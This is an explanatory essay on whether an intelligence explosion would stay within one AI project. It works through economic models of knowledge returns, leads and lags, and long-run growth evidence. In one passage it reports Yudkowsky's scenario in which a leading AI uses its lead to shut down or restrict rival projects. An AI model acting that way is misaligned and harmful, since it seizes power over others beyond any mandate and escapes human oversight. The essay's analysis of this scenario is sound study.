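# Increasing returns to knowledge and whether an intelligence explosion would stay in one project

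## Why the leading economy is not far ahead: the puzzle and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Most of the argument since then has been about whether this could happen and how quickly. Another question is whether one project would rise far above all the others, or whether many projects, and perhaps the whole economy, would rise together with nobody very far in front.

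Economic history bears on that question because economies also use old knowledge to produce new knowledge, and some have more of it than others. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, the economy that starts ahead should get further ahead. Yet the leading economies have mostly stayed fairly close together. The reason matters a good deal for guessing what a lead in AI would be worth.

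### Local and global explosions

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, which would develop tools that help improve one another, keep its main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

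Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools for building better computer tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But it did not take over anything, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his people dispersed. Hanson thought that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

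In this debate, "local" means that one project goes through the explosion largely by itself. Hanson later gave a standard version in his book *The Age of Em*, excerpted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*: a single AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a world scale, find one big innovation in software architecture and apply it to their own system. "Global" means that many projects or the whole economy rise together. In 2008 Yudkowsky sketched Hanson's view, warning that he might be getting it wrong, as a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, so that only the collective can improve itself. The words do not refer to geography, so a company with data centres on four continents could still have a local explosion.

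Hanson (2008) had already compared the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry in *Outside View of Singularity*, and thought that the early adopters' advantage had shrunk each time. He attributed this to better information sharing, which meant that those with a new insight displaced others less, and to competitors' growing dependence on one another. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders. He expected only moderate inequality from the next such transition.

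### Yudkowsky's statement of the puzzle

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what the same closeness between leading nations was evidence of. Many models of very fast technological growth assume increasing returns on knowledge with "constant human brains", meaning that researchers do not get any smarter. If this assumption is right, he asked, "why isn't the leading human nation vastly ahead of the runner-up economy?" The leader's returns should compound, leaving the runner-up further behind.

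His answer, which he called obvious, was that improvements made in one country soon spread to others. By his 2013 figures, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year after inflation and Australia's at about 3%. He argued that China was growing fast because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced, and that the difference did not show diminishing returns to technology in general. He contrasted this with the hominids, whose genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees and who did pull away.

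The China example is weaker evidence than it looks. China did grow faster than a richer country, as one would expect if knowledge spreads. But some of that 8% surely came from building factories and roads and from farm workers moving to cities, and two growth rates are not enough to separate those effects from borrowed knowledge. Australia is also an odd stand-in for the leader. Yudkowsky chose it because he thought that Japan, in his view possibly the most technologically advanced country per head, had probably suffered from its monetary policy. This is a large concession, because it means a country can lead in knowledge and still grow slowly for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

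The premise is also imprecise. He wrote that exponential growth in productivity seems to support increasing returns well. But "exponential" only means that a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, and the percentage can be small. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that one measure of productivity in developed countries grew by about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century and by about 0.25% after the mid-1970s. Growth at either rate is exponential, but if two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. For the ratio to widen, the economy with more knowledge has to grow at a higher percentage rate than the one with less. That is a much stronger condition than "knowledge helps to produce knowledge", and a fall in the growth rate from 0.75% to 0.25% does not suggest that it holds.

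Yudkowsky did not rely much on this premise. He was agnostic, leaning sceptical, about very fast growth if human brains stayed the same, and found it plausible that technology would change life about as much in the 21st century as it had in the 20th. The puzzle is aimed at people who believe more firmly than he did in increasing returns.

### What the terms mean

Economists often treat everything an economy knows how to do as one quantity, the knowledge stock, and write it *A*. They cannot count ideas, so they infer *A* from productivity, measured as output per hour of work or, more broadly, as output per unit of labour and capital combined (total factor productivity). If two countries have the same machines and working hours but different output, they differ in *A* by definition, even if the difference comes from their laws or managers.

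Knowledge can spread because ideas are non-rival, a property that the economist Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas a lathe in use in one workshop is not available to another. Ideas may still be excludable if an owner can stop others from using them, for example by patent or secrecy. Yudkowsky made much the same distinction in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. More than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but an AI that had seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

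Owners of ideas have reasons both to exclude others and to share. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* describes an account of growth, going back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which an innovator needs a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret, to justify the cost of innovating. Yudkowsky gives the opposing example of a novelist, who does far better by selling a book to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it at home. How excludable an idea is also depends on how much its use reveals. A commenter on Hanson's 2008 post pointed out that rivals can usually reverse-engineer a farming method or an industrial process, but have very little to work from when code stays on its owner's server.

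Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from its producers to others, whether by trade, publication, copying, hiring or theft. The frontier is the highest level of technology in use anywhere at a given time. An economy below the frontier can grow by adopting what others already know. This catch-up growth can be faster than any growth possible for the economy at the frontier, which has to discover new technology itself.

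The distance between two economies has two measures, the lead and the lag. The lead is the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, and the lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If the leader is 10% ahead, the lag is a little under five years when the follower grows at 2% a year, and about six months when it grows at 20%. If the lag is instead fixed at five years, the leader is 10% ahead when both grow at 2%, and at about two and a half times the follower's level when both grow at 20%. So faster growth can make the lead much larger while the lag stays the same.

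The remaining term is "constant brains". Yudkowsky meant that researchers' ability stays fixed, with no genetic engineering, faster thinkers or help from superhuman machines. For the argument about nations, the number of researchers must also stay fixed, because growth can speed up simply when more people do research. *Could AI accelerate economic growth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a figure of around 20 million people now working in research and development, and a rough guess that the world's research effort two thousand years ago was 1,000 times smaller. Growth is far faster now than it was then, but because so many more people do research, the speed-up alone cannot show that each of them gets more out of existing knowledge.

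### The argument in premises

With the terms in place, the puzzle comes out as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Returns on knowledge increase so strongly that, with constant brains, an economy with more knowledge grows at a higher rate than one with less.
2. Each economy has only the knowledge it produced itself.
3. If returns increase in that way and no knowledge diffuses, then economies that are otherwise alike diverge, and the leader's lead keeps growing.
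4. The leading economies have not diverged much.

The third claim is nearly true by definition. The fourth is a historical claim about economies near the frontier, and it does not cover the gap between rich and poor countries. If both are true, either returns are not increasing in the required sense, or knowledge diffuses, or both. Yudkowsky answers that knowledge diffuses. This is a good answer, since hardly anyone would claim that France or Japan runs only on its own inventions. But diffusion only removes one objection to the view that returns increase, and does not show that the view is true.

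Another possible explanation is that the countries are not "otherwise alike". Wars, ageing populations and bad economic policy can all hold a leader back, and Yudkowsky's remark about Japan is an example. But this seems weak as a general explanation, because such accidents would have to repeatedly set back whichever country was in front, by roughly the amount needed to offset its advantage.

### Why national figures fit more than one answer

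Suppose we know only that one country has stayed about 10% ahead of another for twenty years, while both grew at roughly 2% a year. Several explanations would fit these facts. Extra knowledge might give no advantage in growth, with neither country learning anything from the other. It might instead give a large advantage, with the follower copying everything about five years late, which at 2% a year also produces a gap of about 10%. Or the advantage might be modest, with some copying keeping the gap from widening.

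Strongly increasing returns should make growth speed up for both leader and follower, so the frontier's growth rate is further evidence of how strong the returns are. This evidence is hard to interpret because the number of researchers has been changing at the same time.

Yudkowsky made the general point in 2008, in one of the posts that he and Hanson collect. His example was Moore's Law, the long-running exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. The same curve could mean that computing power simply rises with time, that investment rises even faster but runs into diminishing returns, or that the curve measures the effort of researchers who think at a fixed human speed. These explanations give different predictions only when something that had always stayed the same changes, for instance if the researchers themselves ran on the newest chips. Hanson replied that one should then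 prefer the concepts economists have tested for decades, and test any new ones on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. That is sound advice in general, but economists tested those concepts on economies that trade, publish and copy, so the tests give little direct guidance about an economy that does none of these things.

An AI project that keeps its knowledge to itself would resemble such an economy, so its prospects depend heavily on which explanation is right. If returns increase strongly and only diffusion has kept nations together, a secretive project's lead would help it pull further ahead, and a small lag could become decisive. In the most local scenario that Yudkowsky describes, a rival seven days behind ends up on the far side of "a technological gulf". If returns don't increase strongly, secrecy would not make the lead grow in this way. A project that still read everyone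 else's papers would keep some advantage from hiding its own. One that also stopped learning from outsiders would lose the benefit of their discoveries and might well do worse, as Hanson thought UberTool would.

A recent version of the argument, about whole countries, depends on the same choice. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* supposes that growth keeps accelerating after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) arrives. An initial lead then widens until the leader produces more than 99% of world output. The essay considers several objections and treats one as fairly convincing, that laggards might keep up by copying technologies the leader worked hard to develop.

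Whichever explanation is right about nations, the assumption that brains stay constant may also fail for AI research. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion mostly because he expected large returns when an AI improves the intelligence that does the research, which no country has been able to do for its scientists. If he is right, a project could pull away from its rivals even if human knowledge never had increasing returns.

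## When returns to knowledge make a lead grow

The puzzle arises only if an economy with more knowledge grows at a higher percentage rate than one with less. This is usually called "increasing returns", but economists use that phrase for at least three claims. One is that doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output. Another is that existing knowledge makes research more productive. A third is that extra output pays for more researchers, who then raise output again. All three can be true while the relative gap between two economies is closing, so it matters which claim someone means and how strong they take it to be.

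### Three claims under one name

Romer made the claim about doubling inputs, which follows from ideas being non-rival. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) explains it with a chip factory. A firm can double its output by building an identical second factory and hiring a second set of workers. It does not have to invent the chip again, since both factories can use the same design. Doubling workers and machines therefore doubles output with no new ideas, and if the firm also has better designs, output more than doubles. In Jones's simplest model, output equals the number of workers times the knowledge stock *A* raised to some power. If that power is 1, doubling both workers and knowledge quadruples output.

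This is hard to dispute, but it concerns making goods, not discovering ideas. Income per head depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per head, so a country that is 10% ahead in ideas will be richer than an otherwise identical neighbour. This has no bearing on whether the lead will grow, since it would be true even if all research had stopped.

Yudkowsky's puzzle depends on the claim about research. The parameter φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge speeds up or slows down new discoveries when the researchers stay the same, which is his "constant brains" condition. Jones describes two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, which he calls standing on shoulders. But earlier researchers may also have already made the easy discoveries. He compares this to a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.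 φ is positive if the first effect is stronger and negative if the second is.

The claim about extra researchers no longer assumes that the number of brains is constant. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Jones imagines a small early population that takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea allows the land to feed more people, and the larger population finds the next one in 800 years. Growth speeds up even if nobody gets better at research. Davidson thinks the loop explains why world economic growth sped up over the past 10,000 years, and that the loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer.

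Leads grow in the strongest versions of increasing returns. Romer set out one version in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* in 1986, four years before his better-known model. In it, the marginal productivity of knowledge rises as knowledge accumulates, so growth can keep speeding up, and large countries may always grow faster than small ones. If the world worked like that, we would need to explain why the leading economies are so close to each other.

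### The idea production function

Growth economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here dA/dt is the amount of new knowledge an economy adds per year, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. If the exponent λ (lambda) is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles dA/dt, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the knowledge stock multiplies dA/dt by 2^φ, which is about 1.41 if φ is 0.5, 2 if φ is 1, and about 2.8 if φ is 1.5.

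An economy with twice the knowledge has to add twice as much each year to grow at the same percentage rate. If φ is 0.5, it adds only 41% more, so its growth rate is lower, even though each of its researchers discovers more per year. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(φ−1), which rises with A only if φ is above 1.

Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge whenever φ is above 0, but more knowledge means faster percentage growth only when φ is above 1. The fact that computers, calculus and microscopes have helped scientists therefore does not show that a leading economy should pull away.

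The equation is a simplification. Jones calls it elegant but says economists have little reason to believe it is correct. A discovery might lead to a run of others, as he thought the decoding of the human genome might. A field can also stall for a long time, and his example is the travel time from New York to San Francisco. If φ varies in this way, a lead could grow in some decades and shrink in others.

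### A 10% lead after ninety years

Suppose two economies have equal numbers of researchers and never exchange ideas. The leader starts with a knowledge stock of 1.1 and the follower with 1. Let δ L^λ equal 0.02 for both, so that dA/dt = 0.02 A^φ and the follower's knowledge stock initially grows at 2% a year. The table gives the results for three values of φ.

| φ | Follower's level, year 90 | Leader's level, year 90 | Lead, year 50 | Lead, year 90 | Lag throughout |
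|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 6.05 | 6.65 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 4.8 years |
| 1.5 | 100 | 350 | 1.22 | 3.50 | 4.7 years |

With φ at 0.5, the lead shrinks. After 100 years the leader is at about 4.2 and the follower at 4, a lead of 1.05. But the absolute gap has doubled, from 0.1 to 0.2, so the two curves move apart when plotted on a linear scale.

When φ is 1, both economies grow at 2% forever and the leader stays exactly 10% ahead, though the absolute gap rises from 0.1 to about 0.74 over the century.

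With φ at 1.5, the lead grows slowly for decades. It goes from 10% to 22% in the first fifty years, a change economists could easily attribute to other causes or to bad data. But by year 90 the leader has 3.5 times the follower's knowledge. The leader's knowledge goes to infinity shortly after year 95, and the follower's does the same at year 100.

In this case, the equation predicts infinite knowledge at a finite date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a vertical asymptote as a sign that the equation must stop fitting before that date, perhaps because the quantity reaches an upper limit. The equation could still be a good description over a very large range before then. If there is a limit, the leader would reach it first and slow down, and the follower would catch up a few years later, unless the leader had used the time in between to stop it.

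A lead can also grow without limit when knowledge has no vertical asymptote. Forethought gives the example of an equation in which dA/dt is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, so growth keeps speeding up but knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time. If two isolated economies follow this equation, the ratio of their knowledge levels squares every time the logarithm of each one's knowledge doubles, so a 10% lead becomes 21%, then 46%, then 114%. A growing lead requires a growth rate that rises with knowledge, which can happen without the asymptote that occurs at φ = 1.5.

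### Why the lag stays the same

The last column of the table may look odd, because the lag stays constant within each row even though the lead shrinks in one row, holds steady in the next and grows rapidly in the third.

When φ is 1.5, the follower reaches a knowledge stock of 1.1 after about 4.7 years. It then has the same knowledge and the same number of researchers as the leader had at the start, so it repeats the leader's whole history about 4.7 years late.

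The result does not depend on the value of φ. Forethought writes yearly progress as a general function f(A) of the current level A. The time to get from one level to another is the sum of the times for each small step, which is the integral of 1/f(A) between the two levels. For the leader to reach some high level B, this integral runs from 1.1 to B, and for the follower it runs from 1 to B. The difference is the integral from 1 to 1.1, which does not depend on B, so the lag is the same at every level the two economies reach.

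A similar lag in years leaves a larger gap when growth is faster. With φ at 0.5, growth has slowed to about 1% a year by year 100, so a 4.9-year lag puts the follower about 5% behind. With φ at 1.5, the follower is growing at 20% a year by year 90 and still accelerating, so a 4.7-year lag puts it behind by a factor of 3.5.

In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, a seven-day gap between two AI projects becomes a technological gulf. If both projects follow the same equation, the rival stays seven days behind. That lag makes the leader a little over 1% more capable if both double their capability once a year, and 128 times as capable if both double it once a day. So he could well be right about the gulf, but it would come from the speed of progress at that moment, and the rival would still reach the leader's present level a week later if nobody interfered. In his scenario, the leading AI does interfere,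 using the gap to shut down or restrict its competitors.

The constant lag depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that the number of researchers stays fixed. If both economies add researchers at the same pace, the follower still has to do the same amount of research to make up the difference, but its growing workforce finishes it sooner, so the lag in years shrinks. The second is that both economies follow the same equation. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first AI takes off because of a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project has. A rival that looked seven days behind the day before that discovery might need a year to make it.

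### From exponential growth to increasing returns

Exponential productivity growth, which Yudkowsky took as good support for increasing returns, cannot by itself produce his puzzle. In a footnote he defines exponential growth as the solution of y′ = ky, in which yearly growth is proportional to the present level. In the idea production function with a fixed number of researchers, this corresponds to exactly φ = 1, the middle row of the table, where a lead of 10% stays at 10%.

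If a growing lead means a growing absolute gap, the argument holds when φ is 1, because that gap does widen. But then there is no puzzle to explain, because when two rich countries stay 10% apart while both grow, the gap between them in dollars per head also keeps widening, as one would expect on this reading.

The same is true of the nuclear pile that Yudkowsky uses to introduce self-sustaining growth. Once each neutron in the 1942 Chicago pile led on average to very slightly more than one new neutron, the neutron count doubled every two minutes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If a second such pile had started with 10% more neutrons, it would have stayed 10% ahead, a lead of about sixteen seconds. To increase that lead, it would have needed a higher multiplication factor than the first pile, or to cross the threshold of one new neutron per neutron while the first was still below it.

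Another difficulty is that the number of researchers has not been constant. If it grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, Jones shows that knowledge eventually grows at a steady rate too, equal to λn/(1−φ). If λ is 1, a research workforce growing at 1% a year with φ at 0.5 gives knowledge growth of 2% a year, and so does a workforce growing at 4% a year with φ at −1. Knowledge grows exponentially in both cases, even though in the second case existing knowledge makes each new discovery harder. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, interprets the American figures as implying a φ of about −2.

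So exponential growth in productivity would point to φ = 1 only if the number of researchers had stayed the same, and even then it would not point to a higher φ. Better evidence for a φ above 1 would be a growth rate that rose while research effort did not. Open Philanthropy describes the world economy's very long-run growth as super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate rose, but this is not such evidence because the number of people having ideas rose too.

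### When one economy has more researchers

Real economies differ in size as well as in knowledge. Suppose now both economies start with a knowledge stock of 1, but one has twice as many researchers. Suppose also that λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries from the same stock.

If φ is 1, the larger economy grows at 4% a year and the smaller one at 2%, indefinitely. After 100 years the larger one has 7.4 times as much knowledge as the smaller one, which needs another 100 years to reach the same level. The lag grows by a year every year. Jones calls this a strong scale effect, because size raises the growth rate itself. Romer's 1990 model has this property.

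If φ is 0.5, the larger economy also pulls ahead at first, and after 100 years it has 2.25 times as much knowledge. But its lead approaches a factor of 4 without passing it, and the two growth rates converge in the long run. This is a weak scale effect, in which size raises the level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. For any φ below 1, the lead that a larger research workforce can sustain is the ratio of the two workforces raised to the power λ/(1−φ). If φ is −2, twice as many researchers eventually produce a lead of only about 26%.

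Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the strong version does not fit the record of the industrialised countries. Over the next few decades, however, a φ slightly below 1 is nearly as good for the leader as a φ of 1. If φ is 0.95, the lead of an economy with twice the researchers is capped at about a million times the knowledge of the smaller one. After 100 years it has 5.7 times as much knowledge, compared with 7.4 times when φ is exactly 1. Jones says that the economics of the two cases cannot be very different, and that the evidence does not necessarily rule out 0.95.

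A follower with more researchers can also overtake a leader with more knowledge, even when φ is above 1. In the earlier example with φ at 1.5, a follower with 10% more researchers than the leader catches up after about 47 years and then pulls away, and its path diverges near year 91, before the leader's. An advantage of roughly 5% would have been enough for it to win eventually. So a φ above 1 makes the race unstable, but it does not guarantee that whoever knows most today will stay in front.

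Jones says the ideal test of this would compare two regions that differ only in size and have no contact, so that each has only its own people's ideas. The larger one should end up richer. Modern countries don't meet these conditions. As he points out, Taiwan uses ideas from the whole world, so the size of its own population is a poor predictor of how fast it should grow.

The remaining possibility is that research labour depends on knowledge, which completes Davidson's loop. In the simplest case, the number of researchers rises in proportion to the knowledge stock. Putting this into the idea production function changes the exponent on A from φ to φ + λ, so the lead grows whenever φ + λ is above 1. If λ is 1, the lead grows as long as existing knowledge helps research at all (φ above 0), whereas with a fixed number of researchers φ had to be above 1. With φ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.5, and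 a 10% lead in knowledge grows as shown in the bottom row of the table.

Most arguments about runaway leads in AI rely on this kind of increasing returns. Forethought makes the same substitution, with AI systems as the researchers. The curves in Forethought's essay on countries come from an even stronger version, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy eight times as large as another also has eight times the growth rate. The research organisation RAND calls a lead in artificial general intelligence a "decisive economic advantage" if it becomes lasting because capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another.

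The loop has been much weaker among human economies since people stopped having more children as they got richer. Rich countries have still added researchers by educating more people and moving a larger share of them into research. Jones attributes about 80% of American growth since the Second World War to rising education and rising research effort across the advanced countries. But the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%, and getting richer no longer keeps increasing a country's population. A lead in output can therefore produce only a limited lead in researchers as long as researchers have to be human.

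## Whether returns to knowledge have been increasing

If the number of researchers is fixed, a lead in knowledge grows only when φ is above 1. Very long-run history seems to suggest that it is, because growth has sped up so much. By the estimates Davidson cites, world output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. But the past century suggests that φ isn't above 1, because the United States puts far more effort into research than it did in the 1930s and isn't growing any faster.

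The two records conflict less than they seem to, because the long speed-up happened while the number of people was also rising enormously.

### Population and growth since prehistory

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested a simple model against estimates of world population going back to one million BC. In the model, new ideas allow the world to support more people, who then have more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology, which in turn doubles the growth rate of population.

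The estimates fit this surprisingly well. Around 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. Around 1900 there were 1.6 billion, and it was growing by 0.83% a year. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Dropping everything before 200 BC hardly changes the result. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the pattern no longer holds. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

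All of this could have happened without anyone becoming better at discovering things. Between 10,000 BC and 1900, population rose about 400-fold and its growth rate about 185-fold. If φ had been above 1, the growth rate should have risen more than 400-fold, unless the extra people mostly duplicated each other's work.

Kremer considered the possibility that knowledge, rather than the number of people, was responsible. Population history can't rule this out, because the same curve would appear if the number of people made no difference and φ were about 4. He rejected it because, with φ at 4, doubling the level of technology would make it grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened when technology roughly doubled after the Second World War.

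He used a similar argument against any φ above 1. Growth in income per head rose from about 0.5% a year to 2% over the nineteenth century. If knowledge alone had caused this, φ would have to be 2.5, and growth would have become infinite around 1933. In fact, growth rose by at most another 1.5 percentage points over the twentieth century.

This is strong evidence against a φ that was always far above 1, but weaker evidence against a φ of 1.1 or one that was high for a while and then fell. Kremer thought a fall unlikely, since science had become more systematic and one innovation should, if anything, have become more likely to lead to another. The nineteenth century is still slightly hard to explain, because world population rose by a factor of only 1.8 while growth in income per head quadrupled. If the share of people working on inventions also doubled or slightly more than doubled, that would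 roughly account for the difference without a φ above 1. This seems plausible for the century in which professional engineers and industrial laboratories appeared, but it is hard to check.

Kremer also estimated φ by combining the long-run pattern with modern growth. If technology grows at 2% a year while population in the research-producing countries grows at 1%, φ is 0.4. On this estimate, existing knowledge helps research quite a lot, but not enough to make a lead grow.

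### Why a hyperbola does not need a high φ

In a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman did a similar exercise with the value of world output. His series runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 each) to about $74 trillion in 2019. A hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises as output rises, fits the series well and reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman put the exponent relating the growth rate to output at about 0.55, so that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

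His numerical example shows where the acceleration comes from. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36.

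In this example, technology grows faster only because the economy spends more on it. With a fixed research budget, each generation would add the same one unit of technology, so percentage growth would slow down. This means φ is 0. The explosion comes from the growing budget, along with the growing numbers of workers and machines. Similarly, in Kremer's model, population growth rises with population even when φ is 0, though a little less than proportionally.

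The end of the speed-up in growth is also consistent with this. Davidson notes that after the feedback loop between output and population ended around 1880, the growth rate of income per head at the frontier stopped rising and settled at about 2% a year.

### How far to trust the early figures

The long acceleration may also not have happened the way these curves suggest. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the early figures to their sources and found very little to support a hyperbolic trend before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

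Comparing several datasets helps less than it should because they share some population data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that one of the two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, by the economist Brad De Long, reuses Kremer's population series. The other, begun by Angus Maddison, relies heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer used for the period before 1500.

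Garfinkel thought a one-off jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fit the evidence at least as well as a smooth curve. Roodman's tests partly support this view. When Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high given what came before, and output since 1990 has been unexpectedly low. Roodman accepted in his reply that growth may accelerate in episodes.

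Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in the same discussion that population estimates for the year 1 are too uncertain to show much about growth before 1500. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration because it has fewer parameters than a series of separate growth phases, and because growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, when the figures are better.

This disagreement about the shape of history matters less for the puzzle about nations, because population was rising in either case.

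### More researchers and no faster growth

The modern record is better because economists can at least estimate how much research was done. Jones's basic objection to Romer's model, in a 1995 paper, was that research effort had risen several-fold while growth had stayed flat.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. As knowledge accumulates, research productivity rises if φ is above 1, stays constant if φ is 1, and falls if φ is below 1.

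Bloom and colleagues measure growth in the American economy as a whole by total factor productivity. To measure research effort, they divide investment in research and other intellectual property (including software, films and books) by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. In the 2017 version of the paper, they find that effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that fall reflects the extra effort, because growth slowed by a factor of less than two. EdCentral quotes a statement from the published version that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth in income per person constant.

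Several economists had objected in the late 1990s that such totals could mislead. An economy that keeps inventing new products spreads its researchers over more of them. Each product might then have as many researchers and improve as fast as before, even though the total has risen.

Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. It fell by about 5% a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. In a large sample of firms, where the data are worse, they found a decline in more than 85%, averaging about 10% a year.

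It would be quite a coincidence if research productivity fell in all these places only because of how researchers were spread across products.

### From research productivity to φ

We can use the idea production function to estimate φ from these figures. If λ is 1, research productivity (growth divided by the number of researchers) equals δ A^(φ−1), so a 1% rise in knowledge lowers it by (1−φ)%.

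Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year. If total factor productivity grew by about 1.65% a year over the same decades, then 1−φ is 5.1 divided by 1.65, or about 3.1, and φ is about −2.1. This is close to the −2 that Jones gave in 2021. If growth were 1.5% a year, φ would be −2.4, and at 2% it would be about −1.5.

If φ is −2.1, an economy with twice the knowledge gets less than a quarter as much new knowledge per researcher. With the same number of researchers, its growth rate is less than an eighth as high.

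The same result can be expressed as r, the number of times output (here, productivity) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Rearranging the equation gives A^(−φ) dA = δ L dt. Integrating both sides shows that A^(1−φ) is proportional to the total researcher-years worked so far, if the starting stock was small. So r = 1/(1−φ) = 1/3.1, or about 0.32. Doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by 25%, and doubling productivity would take 8.6 times as much research.

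The chip figures give very different values. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8%, so 1−φ is about 0.2, φ is about 0.8, and r is about 5. Yudkowsky had made a similar observation less formally, that Intel's processors doubled in power faster than its investment in them. He took this variation as a reason not to expect a single law of returns. That seems right, and it is why forecasters estimate r separately for AI software. But φ for chips is still below 1, so two isolated chip makers with equal numbers of researchers would slowly converge.

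### Could the measurements hide a φ above 1?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why each idea should be expected to raise productivity by a constant percentage, the standard by which ideas are getting harder to find. The objection is fair in general, but a constant percentage is the right standard for the puzzle about nations, because the lead is a ratio. The American figures also show a decline by the more lenient standard of absolute gains. At the growth rate assumed above, productivity rose about 3.3-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell by a factor of about 12.

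The blog Nintil objects that the result for chips depends heavily on which companies' research spending is counted. Including Intel sharply lowers measured research productivity, so perhaps some companies got worse at research, rather than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues used a baseline near the middle of their alternatives. The objection is a good reason not to take the factor of 18 too literally, but it is weaker against the results for crops and medicine, and Nintil accepts that the easy discoveries in physics have run out.

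For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is a bigger worry. Much of the inventing in the 1930s probably happened in workshops and on farms, where it would not count as research spending. If so, effort has risen by less than a factor of 23. But Bloom and colleagues mention that American productivity also depends on research done abroad. Foreign research has grown a great deal too, so counting it might well make the rise in effort larger.

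The value of λ is also uncertain. Setting it to 1 assumes that 23 times as many researchers do 23 times as much useful work. Yudkowsky suspected that the gain in useful work was much smaller. The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, yet he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He called himself a "true cynic" and guessed that social factors diluted the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrived. He also offered a less cynical explanation, that the earlier science had been easier.

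His cynical guess amounts to a λ near 0, and φ depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.5, the 23-fold rise in researchers counts as only a 4.8-fold rise in useful effort, and φ is about −0.8. If λ is 0, the extra researchers added nothing, so φ depends only on how much growth slowed. It slowed by a factor of about 1.8, which gives a φ of about 0.5.

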